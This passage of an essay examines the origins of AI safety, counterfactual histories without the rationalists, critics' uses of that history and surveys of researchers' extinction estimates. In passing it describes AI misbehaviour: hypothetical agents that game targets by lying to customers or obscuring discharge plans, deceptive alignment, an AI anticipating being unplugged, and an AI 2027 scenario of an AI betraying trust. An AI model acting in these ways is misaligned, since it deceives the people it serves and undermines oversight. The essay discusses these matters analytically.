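Shulman is a more doubtful case. He played the gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's AI-box game in 2005, before Overcoming Bias existed, and Karnofsky associated him with that blog and with LessWrong. Christiano was posting on LessWrong by 2010. They might have found the subject elsewhere, but Shlegeris only assumes it. His scenario removes Yudkowsky but keeps much of the circle that formed around him, so it is a better argument that Yudkowsky was replaceable than that the rationalists were.

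One person who replied challenged the assumption about effective altruism. They thought the movement took up AI risk because LessWrong happened to be one of the three communities it grew from, and that it could easily have turned out quite different. The movement's 2014 survey found that LessWrong was then the most common way to discover effective altruism, which supports this view. Without LessWrong, a movement that began with bednets might have kept AI as a minor interest.

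On the other hand, effective altruism also developed partly in Oxford, where Bostrom's institute was already working. Its members would almost certainly have heard the argument there, but nobody knows how many would have found it convincing without the LessWrong readers among them.

This disagreement matters more than any other in the thread, because most of the money for AI safety later came through effective altruists. In the simple model, funders are a separate group who would have been there anyway. But if they cared about AI only because rationalists had helped persuade them, then without the rationalists there would have been no money either, and *x* falls towards 0 however many academics were worried.

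Another reader thought that without Yudkowsky, fewer people would have become interested in rationality, or they would have done so later. But AI safety might have looked less fringe without his more exotic scenarios, such as a virus that kills everyone at once, and its advocates might have talked more about cybersecurity and military robots. Open Philanthropy similarly thought that MIRI had put off mainstream researchers. If that is right, some academics would have taken up the subject sooner without the rationalists.

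Another participant in Putera's thread doubted that individuals matter in quite this way, saying that Yudkowsky depended on older writers about probability, such as E. T. Jaynes, and on the people he argued with. In this view, all the details would have been different without him, but the larger trends would have continued. The participant added that nobody can run randomised trials on society. The claim is hard to refute, partly because the participant didn't say which trends count as large.

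### AI companies without the warnings

David Manheim, a risk researcher, published a much bleaker alternative history in 2025. He was answering people who blame Yudkowsky or the effective altruists for starting the AI race, and who assume that AI development would have been slower and the world safer without them. Manheim accepted that development would have been slower at first.

In his story, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies develop language models as a dull but profitable office technology. By 2021 cloud customers can rent a model roughly halfway between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Companies mostly don't train models on human preferences because it seems expensive and unnecessary, and customers who want guardrails have to add their own.

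The failures begin in 2025. A telephone company rewards its automated agent for closing complaints quickly, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. The company apologises, and firms respond to this and similar incidents by buying monitoring software. A hospital's agent, trying to reduce questions from nurses, writes discharge plans in jargon that the nurses copy out without fully understanding. The hospital introduces a compulsory template.

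Meanwhile, hardware keeps improving. By 2026, a model as large as GPT-4 costs several million dollars to train, compared with a hundred million or more in reality. Once companies realise how much they gain from larger models, they spend billions, and AI progresses very fast. By 2028, they have handed much of the economy to systems that pursue badly chosen targets, and hardly anybody has spent the previous twenty years thinking about the danger.

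Manheim said that none of this was evidence, and his scenario depends heavily on its starting assumptions. He removed Yudkowsky's conversations with Bostrom, Hassabis and Altman, but he also assumed that Hinton and Russell never worried. In 1995, before MIRI existed, Russell was asking what would happen if AI succeeded, and Hinton's public argument came from his knowledge of neural networks. The scenario therefore removes much more than the rationalists. Its dangerous ending also depends on the disputed argument about overhangs.

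A commenter thought the world would look much more like the real one, even without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement. By 2025 AI might be six months to a year behind, led by different people and companies. Students already encountered the idea of thinking machines in introductory philosophy courses, and the chess computer Deep Blue had been a major cultural event. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were predicting when computers would overtake people. Technically minded people would have tried to build better chatbots and Go programs regardless. Yudkowsky did introduce founders to funders, but the commenter called him a catalyst who sped up what would have happened anyway.

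Manheim answered that people who argue like this do not take alternative histories seriously, because they assume that technology follows a fixed path. He asked whether Microsoft and Facebook, with their own goals, would have concentrated on language models. He also said that the world had abandoned solar power for a couple of decades in the 1970s and 1980s. His dates are a little off, since governments funded solar power after the 1973 oil crisis and reduced that funding in the 1980s, but the example still shows that investors can neglect a workable technology for years.

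The catalyst argument is stronger for the 2020s than for 2010, when DeepMind needed funding for research that few investors took seriously. A catalyst could save six months in one period and several years in another.

Manheim and a commenter who criticised him disagreed much more about the pace of AI than about safety. The commenter argued that little would change without the rationalists but, like Manheim, still expected less attention to the possibility of doom and less work on alignment. Shlegeris expects a recognisable safety field because his scenario keeps Bostrom and Shulman. The commenter's scenario removes Bostrom and any direct replacement, and the commenter expects a weaker field. Much of the apparent disagreement about the rationalists is therefore about whether removing them also removes Bostrom.

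Someone else suggested that scandals might have revived the subject. A company making chatbot companions might have rediscovered large language models, harmed some of its users and led politicians to ask what values the machines had. The commenter then thought this unlikely, because people had done so little about Meta's badly behaved chatbots in the real world.

Manheim expected engineers to treat each such failure as a fault to patch. He thought they would have no reason to see a general problem with giving goals to machines, since some intelligent people who know the arguments still don't see one. That is plausible for the first few failures. But bad behaviour also makes products worse, as Sam Marks argued against Ngo, so companies would have had a commercial reason to study it. They would probably have developed something like alignment research for their current products. It is much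 less clear that they would have studied how a system might deceive them once it became more capable than they were.

### A field with different founders

Another forum writer compared the development of AI with that of AI safety. AI researchers would probably have arrived at something like deep reinforcement learning eventually, because experiments show them which methods work. Safety researchers have had much less of this feedback, so the people who happened to start the field had more influence on what it studied.

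This writer imagined the field starting instead with Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute, with Stuart Russell, or with machine learning researchers who began with present-day faults and gradually looked further ahead. In any of these histories, agent foundations would probably not exist, or people would have taken much longer to ask its questions. If machine learning researchers had started the field, they might have focused on verification, adversarial examples and fairness for years, and might not have treated alignment as the main problem.

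The point about agent foundations is convincing, since MIRI was nearly the only organisation that wanted to fund it. On the usual view of the field, the absence of this research would be a modest loss because few people still work on it, though Ngo would call it a great loss. How much worse the field would be without the rationalists therefore depends on whether MIRI's research was valuable, and experts still disagree about that.

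The same writer expected less interest in utility functions, which assign a score to every outcome. This is doubtful, because Omohundro took his argument about consistent preferences from economics, and AIXI, which came from an academic, also maximises a numerical reward. Alternative histories like these tend to credit the rationalists with anything they were known for discussing, including ideas they had borrowed.

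evalu's claim that the early members gave the field better habits of thought also concerns its character. One reply broadly agreed, but pointed out that GiveWell and the effective altruists had brought careful habits of their own. Karnofsky was publishing long criticisms of charities before he took up AI, and he later published equally long accounts of his own mistakes. If he and his colleagues had entered the field anyway, much of this culture would have come with them.

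Another commenter thought that without the rationalists, AI safety might have become a branch of product safety, concerned mainly with whether systems follow instructions. That would be a real loss if an AI can follow instructions during testing while planning something else. People close to MIRI did early and careful work on this problem, known as deceptive alignment, so the worry has some basis. But the idea appeared in Ryan's 1977 novel, and Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* in 2014, so other founders could have drawn on it too.

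One commenter worried that the rationalists' writing had taught AI systems to expect conflict with humanity. Language models learn from what people write, and the rationalists wrote a great deal about hostile machines and the people trying to control them. Without that writing, the models might have learned about relations between humans and AI mostly from science fiction. The commenter guessed that they might then be more willing to work with people who wanted to cooperate, but that the risk of an AI attacking regardless of what people did would probably be higher. A sceptic replied that an AI able to wipe out humanity would foresee attempts to unplug it whether or not it had read about one. Neither side cited an experiment, and the commenter still leaned towards preferring the real history.

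### The seven years after Vinge's essay

The best historical argument for the rationalists' importance is that for a long time nobody else founded the field. Vinge (1993) set out the danger in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, which he presented at a March 1993 symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly different version that winter. The Singularity Institute opened more than seven years later, but it began by trying to build a self-improving AI, so an organisation mainly concerned with safety took even longer to appear.

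A LessWrong commenter who raised this point had contributed to the delay. As a first-year college student in 1994, the commenter read Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which a superintelligence threatens a galaxy, and began to worry about AI. But the commenter assumed that plenty of cleverer people would work on the problem and went into cryptography. Yudkowsky read Vinge as a teenager and at first wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. Vinge was a professor of computer science, but as far as the commenter knew, he never joined the mailing lists or had any contact with people in AI safety.

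The commenter was puzzled that founding the field was left to "a bunch of kids/students" when established scientists had the reputation and connections to do it, and concluded that it must have required a very rare combination of circumstances.

Someone replied that young outsiders usually start new fields because older researchers have more to lose, and that seven years is not very long. The commenter objected that established researchers had founded cryptography, game theory and the theory of computation. But Turing was in his early twenties when he wrote his paper on computable numbers, Ralph Merkle was a student when he helped invent public-key cryptography, and Chaitin was also very young. The commenter admitted that these fields were narrow and mathematical when they began. A young mathematician could make a career by proving a theorem in one of them, but in the 1990s there was no obvious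 career in studying the risks of superintelligence.

The length of the delay depends on where one starts counting. Good called for an association to study the subject in 1970, thirty years before the Singularity Institute was founded, and Wiener had published his warning ten years before that. Weld and Etzioni appealed to other computer scientists in 1994, but their appeal attracted little research on catastrophic risk. *Timeline of AI safety* also lists Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, among the early commentators. He warned about intelligent machines in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy had the reputation that Yudkowsky lacked, but like the others he did not start an institute.

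This is good evidence that a prominent warning was not enough to create a field, but weaker evidence that the rationalists were necessary. AI systems in the 1990s could do very little, and Vinge himself thought superhuman intelligence might be up to thirty years away, so people had reason to wait. As the technology improved, more of them would have become interested. Although nobody took up the problem during those seven years of slow progress, several people might have founded the field in the next fifteen.

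Bostrom's career is the best clue to how long the wait would have been. He became interested in the subject as a doctoral student and founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, after working his way through academia. He did not get his concern from Yudkowsky, who opposed him in 1998. If he would have founded the institute anyway, then without MIRI an organisation studying the danger would have opened about five years later than MIRI did. It would also have studied many other risks, and it might have had fewer donors and readers at first.

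If Bostrom's institute would have failed or ignored AI without the rationalists, the field could have taken much longer to emerge. Horvitz's panel of leading academics considered the danger in 2009 and was mostly sceptical. Russell worked out his own approach in 2014, but he had probably come across Yudkowsky's work by then. Hinton's warning in 2023 is the earliest from a leading scientist that seems not to have depended on the rationalists at all.

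Researchers who started in 2005 would have had twelve years before Christiano and his colleagues published their work on human feedback, enough time to catch up on much of what MIRI's early staff had done. A field that started in 2023 would have been far worse off. When the British and American governments set up their safety institutes that year, they would have found almost nobody with experience to hire.

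## Why the origin of the field is argued over today

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons online. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a large model gains most of its abilities. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it may wipe out humanity before the decade is over. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) reports that the post had more than a hundred million views within a day, and that Coxon gave up Anthropic shares he would have received two months later.

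Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than one in ten. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet. Hindustan Times wrote in *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026) that worries about AI had "exploded into the global consciousness" after Coxon's warning.

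Reporters then looked into Coxon's past. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) traces his interest in the danger to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he came across at school in Oxford. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher" who had never been among the loudest critics of the technology. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that he had spent his formative years in rationalist circles in London before moving to the United States. The question of where AI safety came from, which had mostly interested people who worked in the field, became part of a public argument about whether to believe them.

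### How critics use the field's history

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes the AI safety debate as a dispute among many factions rather than two sides. The critics who bring up the rationalists also don't all want the same thing.

Josh Marshall, the founder of the political news site Talking Points Memo, wrote about the *Journal*'s profile in *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*. He admitted that he lacked the knowledge to judge the technical claims, so he looked at who was making them. He found that effective altruists, rationalists and longtermists were prominent in AI, and perhaps even more so among people who expect it to wipe out humanity. He considered at least the popular versions of their ideas absurd, which made him hesitate to trust their warnings, but he wrote that nobody can conclude from this that "AI is fine".

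Ian Duncan, a software engineer, is more concerned with accountability. He argues that people who ask for the public's trust should expect the public to ask who they are. Former members of the rationalist subculture work at the AI companies, at the safety institutes and at the philanthropic organisations that decide what "AI safety" means, and Duncan wants to know who oversees them. He describes a social scene in which friendships and funding overlap, not a secret society.

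He also compares the community to a religion. In December 2025 nearly five hundred people, some of whom worked on AI, gathered in a Berkeley music hall for a ceremony about humanity's past and its possible end. The comparison helps explain why people might keep a belief, since they could lose friends by giving it up, but it does not explain why people outside the community hold the same belief.

The writer Venkatesh Rao has had friends among the rationalists for nearly twenty years. His *EA Safety* (2026) groups effective altruists, rationalists, longtermists, AI safety researchers and parts of the AI industry as the "EA formation". He thinks most of the group's aims are good but objects to its way of thinking. He says its members readily say they are 60% confident instead of 80%, but find it much harder to doubt the framework that produced the number, including its assumptions about what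 has value and who should set priorities. As the group's power over AI grows, Rao wants people outside it to check that power.

Rao's criticism applies better to MIRI's early theories than to Open Philanthropy, which funded MIRI partly in case its own judgment was wrong. Rao also defines the "EA formation" very broadly, counting anyone whose outlook its ideas have shaped, whether or not they would call themselves members. This definition makes the group's influence look large almost by definition, and hides disputes such as the one between MIRI and its biggest funder.

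SE Gyges accuses the field of concealing its origins, arguing that Yudkowsky is so controversial that people who act on his ideas often deny his influence. Central members of the community call themselves "rationalist adjacent", and effective altruists deny that their version of AI safety owes much to his. SE Gyges treats everyone else in the field as, in effect, a smokescreen for this core group.

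Some of the evidence for Yudkowsky's influence is good, including his introduction of DeepMind's founders to Thiel. SE Gyges also points out that Yudkowsky and Musk attended two of the same conferences in 2015, the year Musk helped start OpenAI. The charge that this influence has been concealed is much weaker. MIRI published the record of Amodei's 2013 conversation with Yudkowsky, and Altman credited Yudkowsky in public. If every denial counts as a sign of influence, no answer could count against the charge, yet someone who came to the field from Russell's work may truthfully deny being Yudkowsky's follower.

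Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) trace the field back further than any of these critics. They group seven movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL, and argue that all seven continue the eugenics tradition and its ideas about intelligence. In their view, the movements' promises of utopia and warnings of apocalypse both come from the belief that superintelligence will transform human existence. This would help explain why some people who fear superintelligence also want to build it.

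In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) draw on this history to argue that AI safety researchers neglect racism against Black people because of their community's intellectual roots. To measure this neglect, they used a language model to classify 69,290 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on safety, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

However, the model had to put each paper in a single category, and Silva and Oduro defined AI ethics to include discrimination. A paper mainly about racial bias therefore counted as ethics, even if its authors cared about safety. Silva and Oduro did find that only three of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in terms of safety, so the two subjects are largely separate, but this doesn't show that eugenics is the reason. They quote Hinton's view that being replaced by digital intelligence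 is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Hinton seems to have reached that view through his own work on neural networks, so people can rank the dangers this way without getting the ranking from the rationalists.

### Foresight and sincerity

Defenders of the rationalists use the same history as a reason to trust them. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, a former journalist recalls going to an effective altruism conference in 2015 and being dismayed to find so many people talking about AI. He wrote an article for Vox saying he feared that speculation was distracting the movement from the world's poor. He had assumed that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists and insurers would already be responding to it. He now says that he was plainly wrong, and that he trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI at the time "much, much more". He also cites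 two forecasters from this community whose predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025 turned out very accurate, although they underestimated how much money the companies would make.

This is good evidence that the community understood how fast AI would improve. It is weaker evidence that the community was right about the danger, because someone can correctly predict a powerful technology and be wrong about what it will do. One commenter, who had once thought AI would come to nothing, accepted that the AI safety community had been right about progress but still doubted that it had made anybody safer.

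A record of foresight should also include the failures. MIRI expected a theory of intelligence to matter more than it did, and the former journalist himself links to an account of how badly some of the Extropians' speculation turned out. He works for Coefficient Giving, which has funded much of the field, though he was a critic before he joined.

Alexander uses the same early dates to make a different argument, against cynics who say that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound impressive, to distract people from present harms, or to win regulations that keep out smaller rivals. He says that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, when he had no company and no job in technology. He adds that people who leave the companies keep warning of the danger even when it costs them money. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise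 not to criticise OpenAI when he left.

This answers the claim that the companies invented the danger, and the critics' own history supports that answer. If the warnings come from a 25-year-old subculture, as Duncan says, nobody made them up to sell chatbots. But a sincere belief can later become useful to a business. Duncan notes that Anthropic has cultivated an image as the careful AI company, and its leaders' long-standing fears fit that image well. Sincere people can also be wrong. The record Alexander cites as evidence of Amodei's sincerity also shows Amodei discussing the subject with Yudkowsky. Earlier and closer contact between them would be better evidence that Amodei was sincere, but it would weaken the case that he discovered the danger for himself.

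### Who may speak for the field

People in the field use its origins to argue about what it should do next. Ngo complains that Open Philanthropy went against the agenda of the field's founders, which implies that the founders had some claim to set the field's direction. He also draws on his history of the companies to demand that safety researchers stop deferring to powerful people who claim to share their aims.

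The LessWrong commenter who thought the baton had been passed took nearly the opposite view of the founders, saying that the future of AI safety now "belongs first and foremost to humanity". This sounds like a call to stop arguing about credit, but the commenter also accused rationalists and effective altruists of avoiding conflict with their allies by working for AI companies, staying away from protests and refusing to ask politicians to stop the race.

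Ngo and the commenter both want the field to confront the companies, but Ngo appeals to the founders' judgment, while the commenter wants the founders' community to stop controlling the subject. Neither shows that confrontation would work. The first people to notice a problem aren't necessarily the best judges of how to solve it, and members of the public disagree about AI as much as experts do.

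### From the origin of a belief to its truth

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a belief just because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because it explained their results, regardless of the dream. Likewise, a fan fiction writer's claim that a superintelligence would resist being switched off should be judged by the argument for it.

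The psychologist Steven Pinker and Alexander argued in the autumn of 2026 about the claims themselves. Pinker objected that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow until it amounts to omniscience. He said that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that each generation of GPT models had been better than the last at many different tasks, and that nobody had a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. He also listed times since 2019 when Pinker had doubted improvements that then arrived.

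Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. He began with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI wins people's trust and then kills almost all of them with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker pointed out that 2027, which Alexander and his co-authors considered the most likely year for the crisis, was then about six weeks away, though he acknowledged that their median dates were later. Alexander is one of the best-known rationalist writers, but readers don't need to know that to judge whether the scenario is plausible.

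Most people cannot judge such arguments, though, and have to decide whom to trust. For them, a speaker's background, past mistakes and motives are relevant. Marshall's position is reasonable for someone in this situation. If he finds that the people warning him have poor judgment, he has less reason to believe the warning, but no new reason to think it false.

Origins matter most when people count how many experts agree. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that the danger is serious, and thinks an expert is three times as likely to raise the alarm if it is serious as if it isn't. The starting odds are 1 to 9. One warning changes them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Three independent warnings change them to 27 to 9, or 75%. But if the second and third experts just repeat the first, the probability stays at 25%. Most real cases lie in between, since people can learn an argument from somebody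 else and still check it carefully.

Coverage of Coxon's resignation often presented experts' agreement without asking how independent their views were. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine experts' warnings. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported Christiano's view that there was a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. But Christiano had been posting on LessWrong since 2010, Coxon had read Bostrom and known rationalists in London, and Hubinger's best-known paper had a co-author at MIRI. These three did not discover the danger separately. People who find the argument unconvincing also rarely take jobs in AI safety, so people in the field would mostly agree with each other even if the argument were wrong.

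Coxon and Hubinger had inside knowledge that most of the public lacked. Coxon said that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears when they talk to the press. He had worked with such people at two companies, and Hubinger could confirm from his own position that the fears were real. Hubinger also had a reason to stay quiet, since admitting that his employer had no plan was unlikely to help the company. Their evidence about what goes on inside the companies is therefore fairly strong, wherever they first heard about superintelligence. Their shared background matters more to the separate question of whether their colleagues' fears are justified.

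### What the surveys of researchers add

A survey of AI researchers in general should give more independent evidence than a list of safety specialists. In the 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers that Alexander cites, over half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Alexander, most of the researchers were academics with no company affiliation, and 72% wanted AI safety research to get higher priority.

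The survey is one of a series that Katja Grace has led since 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the others, the largest of which took place in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers and gave different people slightly different questions about extinction. One version asked how likely future AI advances were to cause the outcome that Alexander quotes, without any time limit. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A result of "over half" in 2024 is therefore only a little higher than the earlier figures.

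Critics have used the survey's origins against it. The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* identifies Grace as a researcher at MIRI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* mentions effective altruism and repeats the complaint that the movement's interest in speculative scenarios distracts people from discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. Grace's connection with MIRI is a good reason to examine her methods, because the people who write a survey choose its questions. But it does not show that her results are wrong, and she has published enough detail for others to check them.

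In the discussion of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader objected that only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and suspected that those who weren't worried about AI had ignored the invitation. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. She paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. A similar survey by another group had a response rate of 4%.

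Her best reply comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the effects of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% said they had a particular interest in the subject, which sets a rough upper limit on the share who belonged to the safety community. Among those who had thought about it only a little or hardly at all, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was still 5%. Safety enthusiasts therefore cannot have produced the overall median by answering in large numbers.

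A truly self-selected group gave very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) includes responses to nearly the same question from people who came to a talk at Harvard. Their average was 50.5% before the talk began.

Even an answer free of this bias may not be independent evidence that the danger is real. Someone who has hardly thought about superintelligence hasn't checked the argument that it is dangerous. Their 5% may come from films, news reports or worried colleagues, or from reluctance to call anything impossible. Grace also suggests that people who say 5% may mean something far smaller, because they aren't used to thinking in probabilities. People who have thought hard about the subject can give a better-informed opinion, but they are also the most likely to have read Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

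In the first survey, in 2016, researchers gave the same median probability of an extremely bad outcome as they did in 2023. The publicity that followed ChatGPT therefore did not create their concern. But *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, so even the 2016 answers cannot show what researchers would have thought if nobody had been campaigning about the danger.

The surveys also don't support Coxon's date. The question Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 had no deadline, whereas Hubinger was talking about the next decade and Coxon about the end of this one. Researchers in the same survey collectively gave machines only a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Many of them could have given a 10% chance of extinction while expecting it much later than Coxon did.

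Grace says these numbers are not reliable forecasts, but that they disprove the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. Alexander needs little more than this for his argument against a corporate plot. The surveys show that the worry extends well beyond the rationalists and the companies, but not how many people arrived at it on their own.

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This matters for policy because it concerns what researchers want governments and companies to do. It is weaker as independent confirmation of Coxon's warning, since it appeared two months after he made the subject famous.

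### Legislators, grants and jobs

Arguments about origins affect whom politicians listen to. Duncan counts more than two dozen members of Congress who said after Coxon's resignation that something had to be done. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, called the affair a psy-op, meaning an attempt to manipulate the public.

Senator Bernie Sanders went to Silicon Valley to ask whether AI would endanger humanity. In March 2026 he posted a video that included Yudkowsky, and he described the people he had met as "some of the leading AI experts". SE Gyges says Yudkowsky is advising Sanders on AI policy, and thinks neither he nor his community should have that role. SE Gyges treats Yudkowsky's history as a disqualification, but people who regard him as the founder of a respectable field see it as a credential.

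Legislators can also look at what Yudkowsky proposes. In a 2023 essay in *Time*, he wrote that countries should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large AI training runs. SE Gyges describes this as a plan to stop AI research everywhere, which is broader than what Yudkowsky wrote. Still, the proposal is extreme enough that people can judge it without knowing anything about LessWrong.

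Researchers who study the present harms of AI have a stake in the argument because they compete with the safety field for attention. Silva and Oduro found that safety papers grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking papers on ethics. They also examined AI companies' frameworks for deciding when to restrict a dangerous model. Most frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but have no threshold for racial discrimination. The chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere are exceptions. Silva and Oduro argue that such frameworks determine which tests researchers build, and that the tests affect which research can get funding.

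If the field's priorities came from one small community, critics can say that other priorities were possible and that nobody consulted the people affected. This is a fair point about how the companies made their choices, but to show that the choices were wrong, critics would still have to compare the harms.

Much more money may soon depend on whom wealthy AI employees trust. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum put this at about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever paid out. The commenter argued that effective altruists could claim some credit for this, since their early interest in AI may have led some of the founders to start the company. Another forum writer was already advising charities to seek a share by impressing the evaluators and donors whom AI company staff trust.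 Organisations with a connection to the movement may therefore gain by mentioning it to these donors.

Rationalists and effective altruists may gain by not claiming credit with some audiences. Amodei and his co-authors distanced themselves from MIRI in *Concrete Problems*, when the association could put off other academics. In 2026, an effective altruist defending the movement's record on AI wrote that it had a "toxic brand" in many places, and that it was "actually best" if people did not credit it with some of its achievements.

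Even people who respect Yudkowsky may not want to be associated with his followers. SE Gyges quotes an OpenAI employee known online as Roon, who wrote in September 2026 that major figures in AI did not take the arguments of Yudkowsky and Soares very seriously. Roon added that the two men's community had made it hard to take the arguments seriously. In the same exchange, he called Yudkowsky "one of the most powerful philosophers of this century" and said that he himself took Yudkowsky quite seriously.

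Such cases lend some support to SE Gyges's claim that people play down the connection, though they don't show a coordinated effort to hide it. A job applicant who doesn't mention LessWrong in an interview may be protecting their career, disagree with most of what the forum's members believe, or have learned more from a university supervisor.
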